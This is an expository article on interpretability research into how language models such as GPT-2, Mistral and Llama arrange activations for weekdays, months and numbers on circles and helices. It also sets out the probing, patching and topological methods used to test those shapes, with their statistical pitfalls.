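# When the geometry of a neural network's activations mirrors what they represent

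## Activations as points in space, and what it means for them to mirror a domain

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The points for related words often form recognisable shapes. The best-known is a circle of the seven days of the week in calendar order, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports in two models. In some models, integers fall along a helix and years along a curve.

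These shapes resemble what they stand for. A circle, for example, returns to its starting point, as the week does. The claim that the model represents the week through this resemblance, much as a map represents a coast, combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Separating them requires a few technical concepts.

### How a word becomes a point

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. At each token, every layer computes something from that token's list and the lists at earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. This running total is the residual stream.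 An activation is the list at one token after one layer, so we can identify it by its token and layer, such as "third token, layer 8".

In the sentence "On Tuesday, she missed her train", the activation at the token "Tuesday" reflects the day, but also the word's place in the sentence and much else. To isolate the day, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, put each of the seven days into the same set of template sentences and averaged the activations for each day, which gives seven points. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also uses seven averages, but takes them from 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?", grouped by the correct answer. Its point for Wednesday is an average of activations taken where the model is about to answer "Wednesday", and the word need not appear in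 the question. Both kinds of average are called weekday representations, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, too many to plot directly, so most published pictures use principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. A plot shows the first two or three of these components. PCA doesn't use labels, so if the days of the week appear in calendar order, that order comes from the activations. But a PCA plot misses structure that lies outside the directions of greatest spread, as Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. For example, when Gupta and colleagues used prompts that named both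 an hour and a day, the first component followed the hour, and the circle of days lay in the plane of the second and third. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, redrew the weekday and month circles in three dimensions and found that both bend up and down through the third, which a flat plot hides.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a quantity from activations. Modell and colleagues give the usual explanation of why something so simple works. Networks seem to keep different features in nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few features are present at any one time, so reading one picks up little interference from the rest. But a probe, unlike PCA, is trained on labels, which is a serious weakness when the quantity has few values, as with the days of the week. A linear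 map can almost always send seven points in a space of thousands of dimensions to any seven targets, including a perfect circle with the days in scrambled order. Testing the probe on fresh sentences does not help, because they contain the same seven days. A fairer test leaves one day out of training and checks whether the probe puts it in the gap between its neighbours.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and how to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers use it to separate one feature, such as the day of the week, from everything else in an activation.

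These tools measure activations but don't show how the model uses the structure they reveal, so researchers also change activations and watch the output. In patching, they run the model on two inputs and replace part of an activation in one run with the same part from the other. Suppose they copy only the part that lies in the circle's plane from a Tuesday run into a Friday run. If the model then answers as though the text had said Tuesday, that plane carried the information about the day for that task. In steering, they push an activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen curve. A common way to find a direction is to take the average activation on text that expresses a concept and subtract the average on text that does not. Researchers then add some multiple of the difference while the model runs. Steering shows that later layers respond to the new point, but not that ordinary text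 would ever have put an activation there.

### Likeness between relations

An activation that represents Tuesday does not resemble Tuesday, so any mirroring must be looser than a picture's resemblance to its subject. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman gave the standard formulation in 1970. They argued that the mental representation of a square need not itself be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between relations among representations and relations among the things represented a second-order isomorphism. Similarly, a structural correspondence is a mapping from activations to the values of a domain (its individual members, such as Tuesday) under which relations among the activations match relations among the values.

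In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) found two sets of vectors whose items relate to one another in similar ways, though the sets point in different directions. The vectors came from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and represented 18 terms for water in its various states, from ice to steam, and temperatures in degrees Celsius. Within each set, they computed the steps from colder to warmer items ("icy water" to "boiling water", 1 °C to 100 °C) and measured how similar each step was to every other step in that set. At layer 10, the two tables of similarities had a rank correlation of 0.62. But the steps among the water terms were almost perpendicular to their counterparts among the temperatures, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same direction.

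When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels in that experiment, the correlation averaged 0.31 instead of zero, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other however they are labeled. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore have been no better than chance. This kind of baseline recurs in other work. They also had to decide in advance that fog is at 10 °C and a puddle at 12 °C, so the pattern the vectors match is partly based on reasonable guesses. Because the experiment compares two sets of vectors in one model, it shows that the model's treatment of water resembles its treatment of temperature, but not that either matches the world.

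"Relations" covers a lot of ground, and the literature on activations moves between at least four sorts without always marking the change.

The least demanding form of mirroring is preserving order, which can be linear, as with the years of a century, or cyclic, as with weekdays. Modell and colleagues tested order for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, measured each year's distance from 1900 along the resulting graph, and compared the ranking by distance with calendar order. The Spearman rank correlation was above 0.99, which shows that the activations preserve the sequence of years but not whether they preserve the spacing between them.

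Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as which points lie next to each other, how many separate pieces there are, and whether a line closes on itself. Modell and colleagues treat a domain as a set of values with distances between them, and assume a continuous one-to-one correspondence between values and activation directions. If the domain is closed and bounded, this correspondence must be a homeomorphism, meaning that it is continuous in both directions and preserves pieces, holes and branching points. The directions for the years of a century must therefore form an open curve, and those for the dates of the year a closed one, though either curve can bend through any number of dimensions.

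Sharing distances is a stronger condition. Modell and colleagues add a second hypothesis, that for nearby values in the domain, the cosine similarity of their activations decreases with the distance between the values according to a fixed rule. From the two hypotheses they prove that lengths along the curve of activations are proportional to lengths in the domain. Straight-line distances between activations are not proportional to lengths in the domain if the curve bends.

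The last sort is algebraic. Days, unlike colours, can be added. Moving forward three days and then four is the same as moving forward seven, which leaves the weekday unchanged. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, state the general condition in terms of groups, which are sets of operations that combine and have inverses. For months, the operations are the twelve shifts "forward by k months". A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns to each shift g a transformation ρ(g) of the space such that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so the transformation for a combined shift is the combination of the transformations for each shift. Activations share the algebra of the months if applying ρ(g) to the point for any month gives the point for the month shifted by g.

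### The week arranged three ways

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. The straight-line distance between two days that are k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7), which gives 0.87 for one step, 1.56 for two and 1.95 for three. Three steps is the maximum, since four days forward is the same as three days back. These distances rise with the number of days but not in proportion to it, whereas the distances along the circle (0.90, 1.80 and 2.69) are proportional, as in the theorem of Modell and colleagues. In the plane that Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, adjacent days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart, which is fairly close to even spacing.

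If the days lie on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, one unit apart, Monday and Sunday are the most distant pair, at six units, even though they are neighbours in time.

A network could instead use a one-hot code, which gives each day of the week its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The seven points are then all the same distance apart and form the corners of a simplex, the generalization of the triangle and tetrahedron to higher dimensions.

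| Fact about the week | Circle | Line | One direction per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The days are distinct | kept | kept | kept |
| Sunday adjoins Monday | kept | lost | lost |
| The calendar week has two ends | lost | kept | lost |
| How far apart two days are | kept, the shorter way round | kept within one week | lost |
| "One day later" is always the same move | kept, as a turn of 51.4° | fails at Sunday | available, but so is every other reshuffling |

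Arranging the days in a line is also reasonable. A wall calendar does this, and it is the better arrangement for telling whether Friday's deadline falls before Sunday's in the same week. As for the bottom right cell, a one-hot code doesn't prevent a network from adding days. A single linear transformation that permutes the seven axes could take the Monday direction to the Tuesday direction, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on back to Monday. But the same code works equally well with a transformation that takes Monday to Thursday and Thursday to Tuesday, so the cycle would be entirely in the transformation the network had learned, not in the arrangement of the points.

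The names of the seven days can be assigned to seven points in 5,040 ways. In the one-hot code, all 5,040 keep the distance between every pair of named days the same as in the correct labelling. Only two do on the line (the original and its mirror image), and 14 do on the circle (seven rotations and seven reflections). So even on a perfect circle, the distances don't determine which point is Monday or which way time runs.

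### Seven points have no hole in the middle

The three arrangements have different distances between their points but the same topology, because each is a set of seven isolated points and all such sets are topologically the same. Modell and colleagues state the general rule that if a domain consists of m separate values, its image in activation space is m separate points.

Topologists describe a shape by its Betti numbers, which count its connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids, in that order. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) lists the values for a disc as (1, 0, 0) and for a circle as (1, 1, 0). Seven points, one for each day of the week, have seven pieces and no loops, so their Betti numbers are (7, 0, 0) even if they are arranged in a ring. Someone who says that a model represents the week as a circle must therefore mean that the distances between the points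 are those of points on a circle, that the points follow one another around a centre in calendar order, or that a closed curve runs through them.

A closed curve is the easiest of these to read too much into, because researchers draw it themselves. Gupta and colleagues fit a periodic cubic spline, a smooth curve that returns to its start, through the seven averages in weekday order. This method produces a closed curve in calendar order from any seven points, even scrambled ones, and the stretches between the days are interpolated. They acknowledge this, and they test what, if anything, those stretches represent. With more values, such as a hundred years or 365 dates, the gaps to fill by assumption are much smaller, and for colours or clock times researchers can keep sampling values in between.

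### Testing for a circle, and what chance would give

An obvious test of a claim about order is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each point once and check whether it follows the calendar. *Exact cost of the Euclidean Maximum Traveling Salesman Problem in one dimension* (2026) gives the number of possible tours through N points, ignoring direction and starting place, as N!/(2N). That is 360 tours for the seven days and 19,958,400 for the twelve months. If the labels were unrelated to the positions, the shortest tour would match the calendar once in 360 tries for days and about once in 20 million for months.

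The one-in-360 probability of the weekdays falling in calendar order by chance applies to a single check, and the probability of finding at least one match rises with more checks. Suppose a researcher inspects three pairs of principal components in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. If these 96 checks were independent, the probability of seeing the calendar order at least once by chance would be about 23 percent. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the checks are not independent and the true probability is lower, but a single weekday circle picked from a large search is still weak evidence. The months are a far better test of order, because the same search would find them in calendar order by chance only about five times in a million.

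A correct tour also shows only that the days are in sequence. Whether the sequence forms a loop depends on the length of the closing step. If the days lie along a horseshoe, the shortest tour still runs from Monday to Sunday in order, then makes one long jump back to Monday. For seven days spaced evenly over a half-circle, that jump is almost four times as long as an ordinary step.

Comparing distances detects this. Neuroscientists have long used representational similarity analysis, which *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) describes. They record the response to each stimulus, average over repetitions, and tabulate how dissimilar every pair of responses is. They can then compare this table, called a distance matrix, with a second one, which may come from a hypothesis about the domain, from another set of activations (as with water and temperature),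 or from behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, for example, distances between activations track distances between the model's output distributions.

Tiblias and colleagues built a version that compares hypotheses about the shape. The candidates include a line, a half-circle, a full circle and a set of equidistant clusters, and each implies certain distances between points. For each candidate, they fit the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces those distances. They then compute the stress on held-out data, which is the sum of squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of the squared distances the shape implies. The shape with the lowest stress fits best. They warn that the scores are often close, and they accept a shape only if it outperforms every other candidate by a statistically significant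 margin over repeated splits of the data.

The days of the week show why different shapes can get similar scores. Across the 21 pairs of days, distances on a circle and distances on a line have a correlation of 0.48, because the two shapes agree on pairs up to three days apart and disagree only on the rest. Activations on a perfect line would therefore correlate moderately with a circle, so a good fit to the circle is weak evidence for it until someone has also tested the line.

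Shuffling the labels also gives the chance level here. Storan and colleagues compared word vectors for the months, computed from a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, with the circles that their theory predicts. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, against 0.35 when they shuffled the month names. Each word has one fixed vector, and these vectors are simpler than the activations of a language model. Cowley and colleagues note that the p-value, the share of shuffles that do as well as the true labels, can never fall below one over the number of distinct reassignments. For the seven weekdays on a circle, 14 of the 5,040 labellings produce the same distances as the correct one, so the lowest possible p-value is 14 in 5,040, which is again one in 360, whatever statistic is used.

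Persistent homology tests for the loop directly. It joins every pair of points within some distance of each other and fills in a triangle whenever all three of its sides are present. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) calls this construction the Vietoris–Rips complex. As the distance grows, pieces merge, and loops appear and fill in. *TIPS* (2026) explains that a feature has a longer lifetime if it persists over a wider range of distances. For seven evenly spaced points on the unit circle, a loop appears at 0.87, when neighbours join. At 1.56, days two apart join, and the resulting triangles fill in slivers along the rim but leave the middle open. At 1.95, every pair is joined, triangles cover the centre and the loop disappears. Points on a line never form a loop, and neither does the one-hot code, because all its points join at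 the same distance.

Persistent homology can detect the hole in the circle without anyone having to draw a curve through the points. But it ignores labels, so seven days placed around a circle in random order would give the same loop. It also works better with more than seven points. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) runs it on clouds of 250 activations. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, which studies the steps in a model's written reasoning, cautions that a long-lived loop need not correspond to anything meaningful. A convincing case for a weekday circle would combine a test for the loop that ignores labels with a test of whether the labelled days are in order.

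### Four claims

If the days pass all these tests, the arrangement claim is true, meaning that their activations are ordered like the domain. People often make three stronger claims alongside it.

The continuity claim is that points between the days stand for intermediate values, so that a point halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday means something like Tuesday midnight. The arrangement of the days cannot establish this, because tests on seven averages don't examine the space between them. The claim requires evidence that real inputs produce activations in the gaps and that the rest of the network treats those activations as intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues looked for both in the weekday circle and concluded that it behaves more like seven separate states.

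The use claim is that the model computes with the order, for instance by rotating two steps around the circle to get from Monday to Wednesday. This does not follow from continuity, because the points between the days could represent meaningful times of day while later layers worked out the answer from another part of the activation. It does not follow from arrangement alone either. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B has the months on a circle where it reads them, yet finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and converting 14 to February. The use claim can also be true without continuity, since a seventh of a turn moves each of seven separate points exactly onto the next. The proper test is to change the position on the circle by patching or steering and check whether the answer shifts by the predicted number of days.

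The content claim, which is the philosophical one, is that the match between the activations and the week helps explain why the activations represent the week at all. Theories of structural representation propose the same for maps and minds. Even showing that a model adds days by rotating the circle would not settle this. The model's Tuesday activation might be about Tuesday because the word "Tuesday" reliably produces it and because it leads the model to write things that are true of Tuesdays. The circle would then be a convenient format for information whose subject was already fixed. The match also isn't enough to determine the subject, since seven points on a circle fit any cycle of seven equally well, and they fit the week itself in 14 ways. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) and Storan and colleagues offer another explanation of the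 match, tracing the circle of months to how often words occur together in text. That would explain why the circle is there whether or not it helps make the activations about months.

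## Circles for weekdays and months

In 2024, most research on the inner workings of language models started from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that every concept has a single direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few such directions. A concept that needs two dimensions, such as a position on a circle, would contradict the first claim. Researchers had already seen circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In a paper published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, Engels and colleagues searched models trained on ordinary text for circles and other multi-dimensional features, without choosing the concepts in advance.

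### Searching without naming the days

The search relies on a side effect of how sparse autoencoders learn. If the activations for a concept lie on a circle, two directions are enough to reconstruct every point, but the autoencoder would need both for nearly every input, and its training penalises using many directions at once. An autoencoder with spare capacity instead learns many directions spread around the circle and uses only those that point close to the current activation. On artificial data, Engels and colleagues found that an autoencoder with two directions used both for every point, while one with ten spread them around the circle. Neighbouring directions on the circle have high cosine similarity, so a procedure that links similar directions should collect the whole circle into one cluster.

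For GPT-2 small, the researchers divided about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters by similarity. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they trained their own autoencoders on over a billion tokens. The layer 8 autoencoder had 65,536 directions, too many for the same clustering method to be practical. Instead, they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each of the about 2,700 connected groups as a cluster.

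They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, setting every other direction to zero and skipping activations that used nothing from the cluster. This isolated the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. Finally, they plotted the leading principal components of these reconstructions and inspected the plots by eye for about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral.

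In GPT-2, the seven days formed a circle in calendar order in one cluster, and the twelve months did so in another. The years of the twentieth century also lay in order along a curve, though they don't repeat. The circles usually lay in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. Mistral also had circles for days and months, with a "weekend" point between Saturday and Sunday and points for the seasons among the months, such as "winter" between December and January.

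Finding patterns by chance is a smaller problem here than the thousands of inspected plots might suggest, because only a cluster that responds to weekday names can show the weekdays in order. The first four components give six possible planes, so the probability of finding calendar order in at least one of them by chance is at most 6 in 360, or under 2 percent. For the months the probability is negligible, and both circles also appeared in a second model. The search is much weaker evidence about how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found no other clear examples in Mistral, and they don't know whether such features are rare, need more than two dimensions, or were missed by the clustering.

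### When two dimensions are one feature

Any two unrelated concepts span a plane, so the weekday circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature only if it is more than a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that maps each input on which it is active to a point in d dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts whose joint distribution is either separable or a mixture.

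Separable means that the parts are statistically independent, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b), and knowing a gives no information about b. In a mixture, b stays at zero on some share w of the inputs while only a varies:

p(a,b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p(a,b)

Here δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0, and the p(a,b) on the right is the distribution over the remaining inputs, which must not overlap with the others. A one-hot code for dog breeds is a mixture, because the coordinate for "poodle" is zero whenever the text is about another breed.

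A circle can't be split into independent coordinates, because its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, whose squares add up to 1, so knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Rotating the axes doesn't change this, because a rotated circle is the same circle. A circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points and so can't contain a large share of a feature spread around it.

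Latitude and longitude, by contrast, may be separable. If a place's latitude gave no information about its longitude, a map in activation space would be two one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. But nearly all cities around 40 degrees south are in South America, Australia or New Zealand, so latitude does narrow down longitude. Whether a map counts as one feature or two therefore depends on which places the text mentions, as well as on the geometry.

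Since real data rarely meet either condition exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so an index near zero means that the feature is nearly separable. They tried 1,000 angles for each plane.
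- The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. The band extends on either side of its centre line by ε, usually 0.1, times the root-mean-square distance of the points from that line. A high index means that the feature is close to a mixture.

If seven equally common days lie at the corners of a regular heptagon, the best band covers two corners, so the mixture index is about 29 percent. With a one-hot code, the index would be 86 percent, because six of the seven days are at zero on Monday's axis.

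When Engels and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices differently, the months fell to 105th. The indices help narrow a search, but many high-ranking clusters have no known interpretation. The indices also ignore labels, so a heptagon with the days in scrambled order would get the same scores. Irreducibility shows that the feature needs two dimensions, but the evidence that the days are in order comes from the labelled plots.

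### Changing the day in the circle's plane

To test whether models use these planes, Engels and colleagues asked them to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", after a short introduction announcing some calendar maths. Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday questions, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month questions. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

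| Model | Weekdays, of 49 | Months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing at random | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing at counting around them, so having the circles doesn't give a model that ability. Mistral correctly answered every question about adding one or two days but got every question about adding seven wrong, even though the answer is the starting day. Both larger models also failed at the same arithmetic in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

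Engels and colleagues intervened on the activations at the token for the starting day or month. They reduced these activations to their five leading principal components and trained a linear probe to map the components onto an ideal circle, with day number α at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). The reduction guards against overfitting, because a linear map with five adjustable numbers per coordinate can't in general send seven points to seven arbitrary targets, while one with thousands could.

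To change Monday to Thursday, they set the two circle coordinates to the ideal position for Thursday. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions, which removed any other trace of Monday, and they copied nothing from a run about Thursday. The position on the circle was therefore the only information about the day at that token. They did this for every question and every other starting day or month, making 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

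The first of three comparisons replaced the whole activation with the activation from a question about the new day. The second replaced only the five leading components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average. The measure was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the answer that the new day implied. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. A negative difference means that the new answer has the higher logit.

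In the early layers, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. In Mistral at layer 8, the average difference for weekdays was −2.58, which corresponds to the new answer being about 13 times as probable as the old one. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question, so changing it at its original position comes too late.

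This probe used weekday labels and the arithmetic questions themselves, so Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in the plane that their autoencoder search had found in Mistral. At layer 8 the difference was slightly weaker, at −2.01, but the plane worked better at other layers. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the one from the autoencoder plane gave −2.32, while the one from the principal components gave 0.029, which is no effect. This is good evidence that the plane containing the circle in the plots is the one that affects the answers.

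They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day and the radius encodes something else.

Engels and colleagues summarised the result on their conference slides as "the circle is causal". The experiments show that the plane encodes which day the question starts from and that later layers read the day from it, but they don't show that the order of the days matters. If the seven days were scrambled around the circle, moving the activation from one day's position to another's would change the answer just as well, provided the later layers had learned which position stood for which day.

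Engels and colleagues found a second circle, for the answer, in Mistral at layer 25. It doesn't show up in the leading components at the last token, but it was clear after they subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. They suggested that the model might calculate the answer with trigonometry. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found that Llama-3.1-8B does use sines and cosines for such questions, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary addition, instead of the week's period of 7.

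### Whether a circle is linear

An early version of the paper started an argument about what "linear" means, and Chris Olah contributed a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. The weekday circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and a linear probe can read both coordinates. Engels and colleagues now agree that their features are linear in this sense, because they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They call them non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension, which is why the title says "one-dimensionally". They also keep the other half of the hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of a few features, but allow each feature a small subspace instead of a single direction.

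If the days were seven independent features, adding the Monday direction to the Wednesday direction would represent both days. On an evenly spaced circle, the sum points toward Tuesday and is about 1.25 times as long as Tuesday's vector, so it would look like a slightly stronger Tuesday.

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. On this view, the specific directions matter little, beyond what correlations between features require. Apollo Research's post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* therefore argues that the interesting fact about the days is that they are in order, rather than that they share a subspace or are similar to one another. A list of features and the inputs that activate them would omit this order, so someone who rebuilt the activation space from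 such a list could put the days anywhere.

The same post warns of a streetlight effect, in which people find things where it is easiest to look. Circles are easy to find because they fit on a flat plot and researchers already knew them from modular arithmetic. The post concludes that ordered structure is probably everywhere, but the failure to find more examples in Mistral fits equally well with such structure being rare.

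### Finding the circles again

Researchers have also found the circles with other methods. Gupta and colleagues found the weekday circle without an autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For every curve they fitted, they confirmed that the shortest closed tour through the seven averages followed the calendar. They measured distances in the full activation space, so the order isn't an artefact of the plane chosen for plotting. *Arithmetic in the Wild* repeated the circular probes on Llama-3.1-8B and recovered circles for weekdays, months and hours of the day at the token that names them.

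Averages over templates can hide variation, so Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the circle's plane and projected the activations from the rest onto it. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, with a root-mean-square radius of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times that radius apart. To find out why, they made seven versions of each excerpt that differed only in the final day, and subtracted the seven versions' average activation from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven distinct groups in the same orientation across excerpts. The preceding text mostly shifts the whole circle without turning it, so the arrangement is present in individual contexts as well as in the averages.

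The months provide a test of whether the circle depends on words or their meanings, because "May" is also a verb. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* tests Gemma 2 2B with either the name of a month alone or the name after the words "The month of the year is". With the name alone, May was out of place relative to the circle in every layer. With the added context, the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became rounder. Word embeddings can't make this correction because they give each word one fixed vector, and the researchers left May out when they computed the embeddings' principal components. The comparison rests on plots and a single ambiguous word, but it suggests that Gemma places "May" on the circle according to its meaning in context.

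## Helices and circles for numbers

Language models place whole numbers on circles, as they do weekdays, even though whole numbers don't repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found several circles and a straight line in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98 percent. All three models represent each of these numbers as a single token, so the token doesn't show that "14" ends in 4.

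### One line and four circles

The researchers began with GPT-J's activations after the first layer for the numbers up to 360. A Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost in a straight line for the numbers 0 to 99 but jumped sharply at 100, so they limited the study to one- and two-digit numbers.

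A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in which activations vary as the cosine and sine of a value, which moves the value around a circle. Its period T is the number of steps in a full turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C gives each of the nine functions in the brackets a direction in activation space and a size. With only one period, the linear term a would stretch the circle into an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, they call the curve a generalised helix. They included the period of 100 because its wave was strong, but also because our number system is decimal, so the formula already assumes something about notation.

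The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 carry information only about the last digit. Adding 10 to a number makes a whole number of turns around each of these circles, so 14, 24 and 94 share the same position on all three. Their positions differ on the line and the period-100 circle. The period-2 "circle" is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero at every whole number.

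To fit the helix at a given layer, they reduced the activations at the first number in each sum to 100 principal components. They then used linear regression to predict those components from the nine functions, and mapped the result back into the full activation space. They also fitted every combination of one, two or three of the periods.

### Testing the helix by patching

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model uses the helix by patching it in. To test the helix for 6 in the problem 6 + 8, for example, they ran the model on a different problem, such as 30 + 8, and replaced the activation at "30" with the one the formula gives for 6. If the helix captures the information that later layers use, the logit of "14" should rise. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of problems, all of which the model could solve.

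They compared the helix with four alternatives: the whole original activation, its first nine principal components, a fit using the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in a. They also tried five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
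| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole activation. Leaving out the line weakens this only slightly, partly because the period-100 circle also gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. But the helix does worse than the principal components on the last three tasks, and on division by 5 it only matches a polynomial with no circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably contain further structure that these tasks use.

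The comparison with principal components gives the helix an advantage, because the regression uses the number labels and PCA doesn't. Two controls address this. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the answers, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit a hundred activations in any order. They also fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20 percent, and it still beat the principal components.

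The second control goes further than the weekday interventions of Engels and colleagues, which would have worked even if the days had been scrambled around the circle. Here the formula predicts an unseen number's position from its place in the order, and the later layers respond correctly to that position. This is strong evidence for the arrangement claim. It also shows that the arrangement includes the information needed for addition, but it doesn't show how the model adds.

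### Adding by turning

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm, which researchers first described in small networks trained only on modular addition. To add two numbers on a circle, the algorithm adds their angles. The network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, so it needs the angle-addition identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

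At period 10, each step is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. In coordinates, 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 8 is at (0.31, −0.95). The angle-addition identities give (−0.81, 0.59), which is also the position of 4.

The period-10 circle doesn't show whether the answer is 4, 14 or 24. On the period-100 circle, each step is 3.6°, so 6 is at 21.6° and 8 is at 28.8°. These angles add up to 50.4°, the position of 14. The sum can be off by less than 18° and still lead to 14, because the nearest other numbers that end in 4 are 36° away. Combining the exact last digit from the short periods with the approximate size from the long period gives the answer without a step that carries a one into the tens column.

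The period-100 circle also repeats above 99, so 25 and 125 share the same position on it. To answer 57 + 68, the model needs something else, such as the linear term, to distinguish 125 from 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark noticed that many of the neurons that help produce GPT-J's answer alternately favour and suppress possible answers in a cycle that repeats every 200 numbers, which would separate 25 from 125.

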